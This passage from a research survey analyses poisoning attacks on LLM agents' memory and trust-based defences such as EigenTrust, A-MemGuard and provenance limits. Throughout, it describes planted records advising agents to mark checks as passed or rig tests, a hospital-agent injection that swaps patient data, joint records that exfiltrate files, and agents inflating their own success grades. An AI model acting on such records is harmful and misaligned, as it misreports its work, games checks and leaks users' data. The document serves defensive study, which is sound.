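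Deleting the original record is therefore not enough. The later entries can also look like confirmation, although they all come from a single planted text. Dash and colleagues describe the same effect in agents that revise their own procedures. Such an agent treats every step that ran without an error as validated, including any that an attacker introduced. It then builds its later revisions around the attacker's step.

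Zhang and colleagues built an attack that uses only real tasks the agent completed correctly, showing that an attacker may not need a false record. Suppose that in several of these tasks the agent was right to delete duplicate rows because they were copying errors. An agent that learns from these runs to delete duplicates everywhere will damage a sales table in which two identical rows are two purchases. The attacker chooses up to 15 such runs, from different kinds of task, and attaches notes attributing each success to this behaviour. The attacker leaves the runs, their outputs and the checks on them unchanged.

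The attack caused the intended failures in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the task and the agent. On one test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 79% to 4%. The attacker needs permission to choose and annotate the runs, and the notes were essential in at least one test, where accuracy was 24% with them and 96% without. A filter that verified the outcome of every run would accept all 15, because the tasks did succeed. To catch the attack, it would have to examine the notes or check where the skill stops applying.

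## Who rates whom when the agent writes its own records

There are at least four ways to assign EigenTrust's roles in an experience store, and their results differ widely. The calculations are small enough to do by hand. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of EigenTrust itself on such a store, although several systems use parts of the method.

### One agent, one score

The most literal way to apply EigenTrust is to treat whoever wrote a record as the peer who supplied it. An agent with its own store is then the only peer in the network, so it holds all the trust and every record gets a score of 1. If the agent ranks records by similarity multiplied by trust, these scores don't change the order, and 23 of the 48 records retrieved in the MemoryGraft test would still be poisoned. Lowering the agent's score wouldn't help either, because all 110 records would still have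 equal scores, and a minimum score would keep all of them or none.

Scoring writers makes more sense when several agents share a store. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) raises or lowers each agent's score based on its behavior. In one test, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began adding contradictory content. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

That approach suits an agent that has turned malicious, but MemoryGraft tricks an honest one. Suppose an honest agent has written 100 sound records, then reads a doctored README and adds ten grafted ones. If the agent's score stays high, the grafted records are trusted too, while a lower score also reduces trust in the 100 sound records.

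The signatures that Srivastava and He propose would in effect treat the agent and other code as two writers, separating records of tasks the agent completed from records that other code wrote. They would have removed all 110 records in the MemoryGraft test, since the attacker's code wrote them. But if the agent followed a grafted method in a task that counted as a success, it would sign the new record itself.

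### Records rated by results

Another option is to treat each record as a peer and rate it by the results of later tasks. Whenever the agent follows a record, a success counts as a good download and a failure as a bad one. Each record then has its own score, so a graft could in principle rank below sound records.

The agent usually decides what counts as a success, and a grafted record can change how it decides. Some of the MemoryGraft records contain advice to mark checks as passed without running them. Suppose a legitimate method for cleaning data passes seven of ten checks and fails three, so its local trust is 7 − 3 = 4. If the agent uses a grafted method and marks all ten checks as passed, that method's local trust is 10. After normalising, the legitimate method has 4/14 = 0.29 of the agent's trust and the grafted one has 10/14 = 0.71.

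If the agent chose between the two in proportion to trust, as EigenTrust users choose suppliers, it would pick the graft five times out of seven. A higher restart weight would not change this proportion, because both records receive their trust directly from the agent and the restart reduces both by the same factor.

Agents overrate their own work even when nobody is attacking them. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), three models answered factual questions and graded their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. If an agent accepted 41% of its failures and all of its successes, a method that works in five tasks out of ten would appear to work in about seven. Its local trust would be about 4 instead of 0, the same as the honest method's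 in the example above.

Ranking records by such grades can be worse than ignoring the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues analysed an agent that retrieves each memory with a probability proportional to *e*^(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is the memory's stored score and a smaller *T* means a stronger preference for high scores. If self-grading raises the scores of wrong memories from 0 to *b*, the agent retrieves them up to *e*^(*b*/*T*) times as often, which is 7.4 times when *b* = 1 and *T* = 0.5. If the agent searches by similarity alone, inflated grades don't affect what it retrieves, although seeing a high grade beside a wrong memory may still lead it to rely on that memory more. Adding EigenTrust to a similarity search would let inflated grades affect retrieval too.

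*Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a related idea, scoring memories by how useful they appeared. Attacks that injected false entries still succeeded about 80% of the time, no less often than when the agent kept every memory. The attacks stopped succeeding once the score also penalised entries of doubtful origin.

Scoring records also gives up the advantage that Kamvar and colleagues saw in scoring peers instead of files. An attacker can reword a poisoned record as often as they like, and each version would enter the store as a new peer with no bad ratings.

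### Records that vouch for their descendants

Trust could instead pass from an old record to any new record the agent writes while following it, as a peer passes trust to a supplier. The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would pre-trust a few seed records that people had checked, and trust would spread from those to the records derived from them.

The peers in the four-peer network can stand for memory records. Peer 1 is a seed record, and peer 2 is a sound record derived from it. Peer 3 is a graft, which the agent wrote while following record 2 and reading a doctored README. Peer 4 is the record of a later task in which the agent imitated the graft. Some agents also revise older records using newer ones, so trust can flow both ways between records 1 and 2, and between records 3 and 4. The scores are the same as before, so at *a* = 0.15 the graft and record 4 together hold 0.394 of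 all the trust.

In the file network, the attackers had to set up peer 4 and invent a million good downloads. Here the attacker can stop after planting the README, much as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, because the agent writes the descendant on its own. The attack edge from record 2 exists because the agent had that record in its prompt when it wrote the graft, whether or not anyone judged the graft good.

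The graft receives less trust if the store never revises old records, because trust cannot circulate between the graft and its descendant. Suppose record 2 has a second, sound descendant, which receives the three-quarters of record 2's trust that previously went back to the seed. Records with no descendants return their trust to the seed, under EigenTrust's rule for peers that have rated nobody. The graft and its one descendant then hold 0.123 of all the trust. But the share held by the graft and its descendants grows each time the agent imitates the newest copy, and a long enough line of descendants would hold about a third. *A-MemGuard*, a proposed defence for agent memory, is based on a related worry that similar attacks become easier once an agent stores a corrupted result as a precedent.

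Such links would make cleanup much easier, though. If someone identified the graft and cut its link from record 2, the graft and every record descended only from it would lose all their trust at once.

Another weakness of EigenTrust here is that it only adds trust. The graft, which came partly from record 2 and partly from the README, gains trust from record 2 and loses none for its connection with the README, however suspicious that document is. *MAP-Graph* (2026), the published system closest to this arrangement, instead traces a record's ancestors and multiplies separate factors for their trustworthiness, the way the content has changed along the chain, and the reliability of the agent that wrote the record. One low factor is enough to lower the product, which then scales the record's similarity score.

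Support from other records does not replace outside checks. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answered questions from a store and wrote their answers back into it. Most runs ended near one of two extremes, and at the bad one nearly the whole store was false. Admitting only records consistent with the existing ones made this worse because it helped the false majority, and false records ended up as 99.3% of the store for every model tested. These experiments drew records at random, and switching to an embedding search changed the results considerably, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary agents.

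### Outside sources as peers

The strongest version scores the documents, websites, tools and people that the agent learns from. Each record takes the score of its source, and the operator pre-trusts some sources, such as the company's documentation. This is the closest match to a file-sharing network, because the sources exist independently of the agent and other parties can rate them too.

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built a rating service along these lines, called Cairn, and describe it in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026). An agent looks up a dataset, tool or other agent before using it, and submits a rating afterwards. Scores start at 0.5 and drift back towards it as ratings age, because each rating's weight halves every three days. A single rating has little effect, and even the worst possible one lowers a new entry's score only to 0.458.

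In simulations, Cairn caught 95% of agents that answered correctly for a while and then switched to wrong answers. It worked only while most raters were honest. When the number of attackers who gave everyone the lowest rating approached the number of honest raters, Cairn wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents.

Cairn doesn't give trusted raters more weight than unknown ones, and EigenTrust could improve on this. If trust started from the operator's chosen sources and raters, a crowd of new accounts would carry no weight until someone trusted had rated one of them well. *The Trust Fabric* (2025) proposes a PageRank-style calculation of this kind for networks of agents, but it also allows the starting trust to be uniform, which would give every false identity a share of it.

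Even so, scoring sources would have worked poorly against the MemoryGraft document, because all 110 records came from one note and would have had the same score. Suppose a rater checked every record and caught all ten grafts. The note's local trust would still be 100 − 10 = 90, because the sound records that hid the grafts would also count in its favor. A source with the 5% error rate of honest peers in Kamvar and colleagues' simulations would average 104.5 − 5.5 = 99 for the same number of records. A rater who had dealt only with these two sources would give 48% of their trust to the note and 52% to the honest source.

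Scoring sources also requires the agent to track where each record came from through every summary and rewrite. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, bases a defence on labels that record this origin and states that its guarantees hold only if the labels are correct when the memory is written. Ratings also mean little until a source has several users. A popular software package may have thousands, but the README of a private project may be read only by the agent itself.

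### What EigenTrust takes for granted

EigenTrust relies on many separate raters, but ten records written by one agent all come from the same rater. Other models can be added as judges, but they contribute less than the same number of independent raters would. Asadolahi and colleagues had three versions of GPT-5.4 regrade the answers in Claude Haiku 4.5's memory, and the errors of the two strongest judges correlated at 0.69. The stored scores' correlation with the truth was 0.22 before correction, 0.27 after correction with the judges' average, and 0.81 after correction with a checker that looked up outside evidence.

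*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had more success with models from different developers. Two models each carried out a task twice, a third compared the runs and proposed lessons, and the store kept only lessons that both of the first two approved. On one set of customer-service tasks, 5% of the stored lessons endorsed a mistake from the original runs, versus 11% for a method that compared four runs by one model. In a separate test, requiring both approvals rejected 88% of incorrect lessons and kept 82% of correct ones.

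These mistakes were unintentional, however. The reviewers all worked from the same evidence, so a doctored document in it would have reached every one of them. Different models may make different errors, but their judgments are not independent when they all rely on the same README.

Identities also need to be hard to create. An attacker can add a new record with almost no effort, and a new web page or user account with little more. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das consider an attacker who uses a few accounts, or an information feed that the agent reads, to plant coordinated entries. Louck calls the resulting appearance of agreement "manufactured corroboration". In Louck's system, an untrusted memory can prompt a consequential action, such as a payment, only if two independent trusted parties confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that specific action. A company registry and a bank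 would count as two such parties, while copies of a web page would not count at all.

EigenTrust requires raters that can recognise a bad file. An agent that skips its checks gets a result that looks fine, so the poisoned memory gets a good rating.

According to *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), most methods for learning from experience take their success signal from the task environment, software tests or a benchmark's answers. One exception, ReasoningBank, uses a language model's assessment of each run. Outside tests are a better basis for ratings, provided the agent cannot alter them. In at least one MemoryGraft record, the recommended step is to change the checks so that they always pass.

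The pre-trusted set must also be free of attackers. Pre-trusting the agent, as an operator might do after installing it and choosing its model, would put the grafted records inside that set. If restarts went equally to all 110 records in the MemoryGraft store, the ten poisoned ones would receive 9.1% of them. If those ten passed trust only to one another, they would hold at least 9.1% of all trust at any restart weight, even if no sound record rated them well. The pre-trusted set therefore has to come from a list that someone outside the agent has checked, kept where the agent's code cannot change it.

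The hardest assumption to satisfy is that attack edges are rare. On Maze, Ted had to choose to download Larry's file. An attacker who gets text into an agent's prompt can influence both the record the agent writes and its verdict on whether the task succeeded, which is like supplying the file and also writing its rating. The limit on a collective's trust still holds, but it gives little protection. If grafts attract a quarter of the trust that sound records pass on, they end up with 59% of the total at *a* = 0.15.

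### What an operator could still borrow

Seeding the store with externally verified records would help even if the agent's own ratings were useless. An operator could check these records by hand and add them before the agent began saving its own. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest doing this early. When they added a limited number of verified records, the timing mattered more than the records' share of the store, because the first few steps largely determined the direction in which the store developed.

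Limiting each source's influence would also help. Suppose the MemoryGraft note were one of ten equally trusted sources, each dividing its trust equally among its records. The note's 110 records would share a tenth of the trust, and the ten grafts among them would hold less than 1% of the total. If the note contained only grafts, they would hold the whole tenth, but adding more grafts would not increase that share. The attacker would need more sources to exceed it, so the limit would work only if the operator did not automatically give every new document an equal share.

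*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) simulated a similar cap, which sets the maximum reliability that statements from each channel can be given. With the cap, fifty false statements from a low-trust channel failed to overturn a belief based on four trusted statements, though they did overturn it under a simple majority rule. But the attack always succeeded when the false statements arrived through a trusted tool. The cap also blocked true corrections from low-trust channels. In tests where a reliable source used such a channel, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%.

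The third feature worth keeping is the cautious trial of new records, as in EigenTrust's 10% allowance for newcomers. Simulations by Chard and colleagues show that a stricter rule can backfire. When agents chose peers in proportion to trust, Cairn identified liars with an F1 score of 0.94, where F1 combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were correct, and 1 is perfect. When agents used only peers above a minimum trust score, F1 fell to 0.07, because they stopped using suspicious peers and collected no more evidence against them.

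An agent would need a safer way to run these trials than a file network does, because a graft that uploads customer data can do its damage the first time the agent follows it, while a fake song only wastes a few minutes. The operator could test new records on made-up data with no internet access and have a person, or a program the agent cannot modify, judge the results. These judgments would also serve as ratings that the agent did not write.

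## Trust scores from content checks, consensus and outcomes

Several agent memory systems already assign trust scores to their records, using methods other than EigenTrust. They base these scores on three kinds of evidence: the record's text, its agreement with other records, and the results of tasks in which agents use it. The kind of evidence also determines who rates the record and whether that rater is independent of it.

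### A guard model that reads each record

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests a trust score on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patients. The staff share one memory, so a false record from one user can mislead another. The attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user's account. The attacker asks a legitimate question and adds a false instruction, which in this test says that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. If the agent saves the exchange, a later question about the first patient may return the second patient's data.

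The defence scores each candidate record for the agent's memory from 0 to 1. A guard model checks whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer matches the correct one. Other checks compare the answer with the dataset's labels and look for dangerous code and typical attack wording. Only high-scoring records enter the memory. When the agent later searches the memory, the defence lowers each score according to the record's age, drops records below a threshold, and ranks the rest by similarity and trust combined.

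Sunil and colleagues ran 101 poisoned queries against two models, each acting as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the scoring stage. Their scores averaged 0.28 and none exceeded 0.4, so the defence rejected all 23 and the memory stayed empty. Only two of the 23 were traced to poisoned queries, so most of the rejected records were apparently legitimate. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, 151 candidates reached scoring. The defence rejected 69, which scored between 0.28 and 0.40, and accepted the other 82, which all scored a perfect 1.0, although 54 of them were poisoned.

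The later stages could not repair this, because every accepted record had the same score. Lowering scores with age leaves an honest record and a poisoned one of the same age with equal scores, so a threshold removes both or neither. Ranking by similarity and trust together gives the same order as ranking by similarity alone, as it also does when one agent wrote all the records and each takes that agent's score. At a retrieval threshold of 0.5, all 82 records would have stayed available. In the GPT-4o-mini run, decay and thresholds had nothing to act on.

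Poisoned records passed the test even though it included the correct answers. One likely reason is that each attack came with a genuine medical calculation, so the agent's answer could be right while the instruction saved beside it was false. The 54 poisoned records also contained the label "Knowledge:", one of the phrases the keyword check was meant to catch, and the paper does not explain how they passed that check. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defence filtered for the model's confidence rather than for safety.

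The guard's ratings are not independent of the records, because the guard is the same model as the agent and reads text that the attacker helped to write. An argument that works on the agent can therefore work on the guard too. The dataset's labels are independent, but an agent in ordinary use has no labels. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking claims, such as a claim that a patient number has moved, against a database that users cannot alter. This would provide an independent rating.

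Content checks can work better than they did in the hospital test, and their scores need not be all-or-nothing. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared this defence with others on 1,227 attack cases and ten models. Without a defence, poisoned memories produced the behaviour the attacker wanted in 63% of cases on average, and in 67% for GPT-5, the most vulnerable model. With the trust-score defence, attacks still succeeded in 27% of cases on average, while accuracy on clean tasks fell only from 94.4% to 93.0%.

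### Honest records already in the store

Sunil and colleagues also tested the attack with no defence. They wrote 50 versions of the false instruction. After two poisoned exchanges, they asked an innocent question about the patient. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
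| Six honest records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six honest records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six honest records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate records in memory cut the attack's success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 62% to 6.67%. Two of the six concerned the patient under attack, and those two probably caused most of the drop. The agent searched its memory by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A poisoned record mentions two patient numbers and an ordinary question mentions only one, so legitimate records about that patient were usually a closer match to the question.

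Retrieving more records weakened this protection. In the last two rows of the table, the attacker had planted four poisoned records, which made no significant difference when the agent retrieved three records. The store held six honest records and four poisoned ones, so an agent that retrieved ten got all of them.

This is good evidence for seeding a store with verified records, at least on the subjects those records cover. Sunil and colleagues expect real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder to poison. But the protection came from records close to the question, and an attacker can choose a patient or task that nobody has asked about yet.

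### Letting the retrieved records vote

In the hospital test, honest records helped by crowding out the poisoned ones. *A-MemGuard* instead compares the records an agent has retrieved and discards those that disagree with the rest. For each request, the agent retrieves several related records, normally four. The model works out a response from each record separately and reduces that response to a chain of things and the relations between them. A judge model then summarises the reasoning that most chains share and checks each chain against the summary.

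Suppose a user asks an agent to clean a dataset. Three records lead to filling in missing values and then checking the result, while the fourth leads to marking the check as passed without running it. The system drops the fourth record and saves its chain in a separate memory of "lessons". Before the agent acts, it compares its plan with those lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one of them.

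The paper reports that this cuts attack success by over 95%, which holds for the retrieval stage on an agent that handles health records, where the success rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Measured by the agent's final action, the rate fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. On general-knowledge questions, the final rates fell from 28–54% to 18–43%. Against an attack like MINJA, they fell from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama-3.1-8B.

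The defence roughly doubled the text the health-record agent processed. Accuracy on clean health-record tasks fell in three of four set-ups, in the worst case from 83.0% to 71.3%, though accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose in three of four.

Retrieving more records made A-MemGuard more effective. As the number rose from two to eight, the attack's final success rate on the health-record agent fell from 42% to 4%. In the hospital test, retrieving more records had helped the attacker. The difference probably comes from which records the larger searches added and how the agent used them. A-MemGuard's tests assumed a mostly clean memory, so most of the extra records it compared were clean. In the hospital test, two-fifths of the store was poisoned by the end, the poisoned records ranked low in the search results, and nothing compared the records with one another.

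The method relies on poisoned records leading to visibly different reasoning. As evidence, *A-MemGuard* compares relations extracted from benign and malicious interactions and finds that under 1% appear in both. It doesn't report the overlap between two sets of benign interactions, which might also be low if the model words the same relation in different ways. The 1% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

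In this system, the raters are the other records. They are independent of the record under test only if they come from separate experiences. In a store with one writer, several records may derive from the same README, and a copy of a grafted record counts as support for the original.

### When most of the votes are false

*A-MemGuard* assumes that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious, but only the few records the agent retrieves take part in the vote. An attacker who can steer retrieval can therefore decide which records vote. In the MemoryGraft test, poisoned records made up 9.1% of the store but 47.9% of the records retrieved, which averaged four per request. If each of four records had a 9.1% chance of being poisoned, independently of the others, poisoned records would hold a majority in 0.3% of searches. At 47.9%, they would hold a majority in 28% and tie in another 37%. Real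 retrieved records are not independent, because poisoned records cluster on the subjects the attacker chose, but a store can clearly be more than 90% clean while poisoned records still win many votes.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested A-MemGuard against a false majority. The attacker can write to the agent's memory and fills it with forged notes stating that safety checks are already complete. Later notes cite earlier ones as precedent, until honest records look unusual. On a health-record agent, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, with or without A-MemGuard. A-MemGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. These differences, three and five trials out of 50, are small enough to be chance.

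Karamchandani and colleagues state that A-MemGuard catches attacks that add few records, such as MemoryGraft, but they report no test of this. Given how many poisoned records the MemoryGraft searches returned, A-MemGuard would probably catch the attack on only some requests.

Their own defence, SENTINEL, checks content for signs of forgery, such as a note that cites more earlier runs than the store contains. It cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6%. In a preliminary test, an attacker who knew the patterns it checks for and reworded the notes got past it.

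A-MemGuard gives every record one vote, so an attacker gains influence by adding records, much as a seller's friends could raise a plain eBay score. EigenTrust would give the forged notes no weight unless a trusted record linked to one of them. However, an agent can create such a link itself, as it does with grafts.

### Records that do harm only together

An attacker does not always need a majority. They might plant one record stating that a company has a second server, another stating that this server is faster, and a third giving its location. Each looks like an ordinary note, but an agent that retrieves all three may send its files to the attacker.

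*MemIncept* automates the search for such combinations by selecting ordinary-looking requests whose records are likely to be retrieved for a future task and to steer the agent together. It succeeded about as often as openly malicious attacks, but was hard for automated filters and human reviewers to spot.

These sets are the memory counterpart of a malicious collective, but are harder to deal with in one respect. Colluding peers raise one another's scores, but one of them must eventually send a fake file, which a user can rate. In these sets, no single record has to be bad enough to earn a low rating. A-MemGuard would probably miss them too, because it derives a response from each record separately and every response could be harmless.

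Gao and colleagues compared defences against a single harmful record, sets of records that do harm together, and records that stay harmless until a particular situation arises. The figures show how often the attack changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

| Defence | Single harmful record | Several records together | Waits for a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Trust score of Sunil and colleagues | 8% | 30% | 37% |
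| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model judging each new record | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Three kinds of defence combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

All of these defences did best against attacks that used a single record, where the harm is visible when the agent saves it. A check at that point cannot detect harm that arises only when an agent combines several records or meets a certain situation.

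Gao and colleagues tested whether the sets really acted jointly by removing records from what the agent had retrieved and measuring how far its answer changed. If removing one record has an effect Δ₁, removing another has Δ₂, and removing both has Δ₁₂, the interaction between them is

Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

If the harm needs both records, removing the first, the second or both has the same effect, say 1, and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each record causes half the harm on its own, the interaction is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The measured average was 0.18, while removing the whole set had an effect of 0.48, so the records depended on one another only in part. Honest advice spread over several records could produce the same pattern, so the test can locate an influence without showing whether it is harmful.

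Joint attacks also have a practical weakness, because a single search must retrieve all their pieces. Under the defences that check records before saving them, 39% of these attacks got into memory but failed because their pieces were not all retrieved together.

A set of poisoned records may be detectable from how the records arrived, even if it isn't from their text. Deshmukh and Das check whether a batch of retrieved records shares a writer, arrived in a burst or came from the same context. With Llama-3.1-70B, a judge that read entries one at a time flagged only 31% of the poisoned cases, while the check on origins and timing caught at least 93%. In a store with one agent, all records share a writer, so that signal doesn't help, but 110 records saved at once from a single README would stand out. The attacker could make them less conspicuous by spreading them over several documents and weeks.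 As a rater, this check is independent of the records as long as neither the agent nor the attacker can alter the log of who wrote what and when.

### Ratings from later results

A record's trust can also depend on what happens when agents use it. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to groups of agents that have private and shared memories. Each record has a trust value between 0 and 1. After every task, the trust value of each record the agents used rises by 0.03 if the task succeeded and falls by 0.05 if it failed. A separate usefulness score moves a fifth of the way towards +1 after a success or −1 after a failure. The system ranks records by trust, usefulness, relevance and signs of risk. It can block a record when an agent writes, retrieves or shares it, or when another agent tries to reuse it.

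With these steps, a record's trust tends to rise if more than 62.5% of the tasks that use it succeed, because gains and losses balance at that rate (0.03 × 0.625 = 0.05 × 0.375). This threshold reflects real success only if the reports are accurate. If an agent graded itself and accepted 41% of its failures, as GPT-5.4 did in the tests of self-grading, a method that worked 36% of the time would be reported as succeeding about 62% of the time, and its trust would stay about the same.

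The update also gives the same credit to every record the agent used. If an agent uses three sound records and one graft and the task succeeds, the graft gains as much trust as the others. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a success does not show that each record helped. This problem rarely arises in a file-sharing network, because the user knows which peer sent which file.

They tested the system on several attacks, including a version of MemoryGraft adapted to questions about long conversation histories. Three of the eight agents in each group were malicious. With the model Qwen3.5-122B, the share of honest agents' final answers that were wrong after retrieving poison fell from 38.2% to 0.9%, and the share of tasks that succeeded rose from 54.0% to 74.3%. With PIGuard, a filter that screens retrieved text for planted instructions, more answers were wrong in this way (5.9%), but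 more tasks succeeded (79.1%).

The success signal came from the benchmark's own answers, so the rater was independent of both the agent and the record, but the test was easier than ordinary use. On a task where agents choose actions in simulated apps, removing this feedback lowered the success rate from 88.4% to 67.7% and raised the damage from 0.1% to 16.3%. Removing it also changed how agents built and shared memories, so the trust updates may account for only part of the difference. Keeping the feedback but blocking records only at retrieval was about as bad, with 65.0% success and 21.6% damage, because poison may already have spread through the shared memory by the time of a search.

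*MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, stores a verifier's judgment with each record, as well as how often agents have used the record and which other records it conflicts with. The system uses this information to retrieve, merge and archive records. On four benchmarks it outperformed ReasoningBank in all 16 combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. A control version that used only the verifier also improved performance, but most of the gain came from storing the verifier's judgments and using them later. The tests used ordinary tasks, so they don't show how the system would handle a deliberate attack. The ratings are only as independent as the verifier, and a verifier that reads only the agent's own account of a run would accept any false claim of success in it.

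### Rating the agent that wrote the record

*SuperLocalMemory* gives each writing agent a Bayesian score, which starts from a prior expectation and changes as evidence comes in. An agent's trust is

α / (α + β),

where α measures the good evidence and β the bad. Every agent in the tests started with α = 2 and β = 1, a trust of 0.667. Bad evidence includes content that contradicts earlier records and unusual bursts of writing. If trust falls below 0.3, the agent can no longer write or delete.

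The test agent that turned bad lost 72% of its trust, but it would have made most of its bad writes before being blocked. If each of its 100 bad writes added the same amount to β, its trust would have fallen below the blocking threshold of 0.3 at about the 77th. After ten bad writes, the number of grafts in the MemoryGraft store, its trust would still have been 0.71.

The bad records also stay in the store, and in the system the paper describes, trust does not yet affect the order of search results. But the system logs who wrote and changed each record, so an operator who noticed the problem could find everything the agent had written.

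Here the memory system rates the agents and is separate from them, but some of its evidence still depends on what the store already holds. A check for contradictions will miss a false statement on a new subject, and it may penalize an honest agent for correcting a poisoned store. The test avoided these cases by having the bad agent write contradictory content.

### A filter that cuts off its own evidence

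Of the systems discussed here, the rating service Cairn is the most similar to EigenTrust in having many independent raters. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, Cairn's F1 score for identifying liars fell sharply when agents used only peers above a minimum trust score.

F1 is calculated from precision, the share of accused agents that really are liars, and recall, the share of liars that the system accuses:

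F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If there are 16 liars and the system accuses ten agents, eight of them correctly, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system cannot score well by accusing everyone or by accusing only the agent it is most sure about.

Asking randomly chosen agents gave an F1 of 1.00, slightly better than choosing them in proportion to trust. The hard filter, which allowed only agents with enough ratings and a score of at least 0.5, gave 0.07. If every accusation was correct, the filter caught fewer than 4% of the liars.

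The filter steers requests away from suspect agents, so an agent with one bad rating would receive no further ratings. That rating would gradually lose weight until the agent's score was close to an unknown agent's. As a result, the filter can no longer distinguish a liar from an honest agent that had one bad result.

A trust threshold on stored records carries the same risk. A record that never reaches the prompt is never used in a task, so an unpoisoned record with a poor first score can't improve its score. The GPT-4o-mini run in the hospital test was an extreme case, since the defence rejected every record before an agent could use it. EigenTrust continues to gather evidence by choosing peers in proportion to their trust and reserving a 10% chance for new ones.

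Independent ratings can also measure something other than reliability. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents. Its average ratings had almost no correlation with the upvotes the agents received (0.03). A second model rated some of the same comments and agreed closely with the first (a correlation of 0.85). Neither model ran the agents it rated, but both were reading the agents' own words, so their agreement does not show that the comments were true.

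Even a correct bad rating is useful only if the agent finds it in time. Cairn lets agents describe a task and search earlier reviews for a suitable tool. In a test on its live data, the tool an agent had used appeared among the first five results 34% of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, compared with 72% for other tools. Reports of failure resemble a description of the task less than reports of success do. An agent that stores its warnings as ordinary records and searches by similarity is therefore likely to miss many of them. Attaching the warning to the record it concerns, as *MemGuard* does with its verifier's judgments, avoids this problem because the agent retrieves both together.

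## Trust inherited from the source of a memory

In EigenTrust, a peer's score is the sum of the trust others give it, so a peer with enough support can score higher than any of its supporters. Trust can also pass between memories under a stricter rule, where a record that an agent derives from a document or an older record inherits trust from that source but can never have more than the source had. This rule doesn't require ratings from the agent, but it does require an accurate history of where each record came from.

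### What a signature proves

The signatures that Srivastava and He propose would establish who wrote each record. The agent holds a private key *K* in a protected part of the computer. When it has completed a task and the environment has confirmed the result, it joins the request *q* and the trace *R*, computes a hash of them (a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes), and signs it:

σ = Sign(*H*(*q* ‖ *R*), *K*).

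Whenever the agent searches its store, it checks each signature with a matching public key and drops the records that fail. Srivastava and He did not test this defence.

A valid signature proves that the agent wrote the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the agent's inputs were clean.

In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested signatures alone against three simulated attacks. The signatures stopped an attack modelled on AgentPoison but failed against one modelled on MemoryGraft and another in which the agent assembled the harmful record itself from planted material. In these simulations, poisoned content enters only by routes that the agent or its operator already permits, so it can carry a valid signature.

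### How a memory loses its origin

Provenance laundering is the loss of an untrusted origin when a trusted party summarises or rewrites the content. For example, a web page might advise marking a data check as passed whenever the check delays a report. The agent saves the summary "To avoid delays, mark the check as passed." After a later report goes out on time, it saves the lesson "Marking the check as passed keeps reports on schedule." The advice has not changed, but it now reads like the agent's own experience and no longer mentions the web page.

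Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often outside content loses its origin when a model saves it as a memory. They had six small open models turn outside content into memories, without instructions to keep track of sources. On attacks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, 96% to 100% of the memories presented the outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. With one of the models, only 8% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action, yet 99% of the memories had lost their origin. A test of only the agent's behaviour would miss most of these memories.

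Dabirsiaghi (2026) traced the same loss to software design in *Compaction Laundering*. When summarising long sessions, five of nine coding agents usually attributed planted outside text to the user. The other four, which kept a record of each message's author, never did.

### No more authority than the least trusted source

Xu and colleagues' remedy limits the authority of each claim *q* in a memory to that of the least trusted observation supporting it:

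auth(*q*) ≤ min{auth(*o*₁), …, auth(*o*ₙ)}.

The only exception is a recorded confirmation from the user for that particular action. Sources rank, from lowest to highest, as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The summary of the web page therefore stays external, and so does the lesson. The platform that runs the agent sets these labels and the language model cannot change them, so including the words "the user confirmed this" in a memory does not raise its label.

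The agent can still read an external memory. Before it acts, a program that Xu and colleagues call a firewall checks whether the memories behind the action have enough authority for its risk. The agent can look something up based on external content alone, but it needs the user's confirmation to make a purchase, delete a file or change a password. The firewall finds the memories behind an action by matching details such as the account or file name. If several memories match, it uses the authority of the least trusted one.

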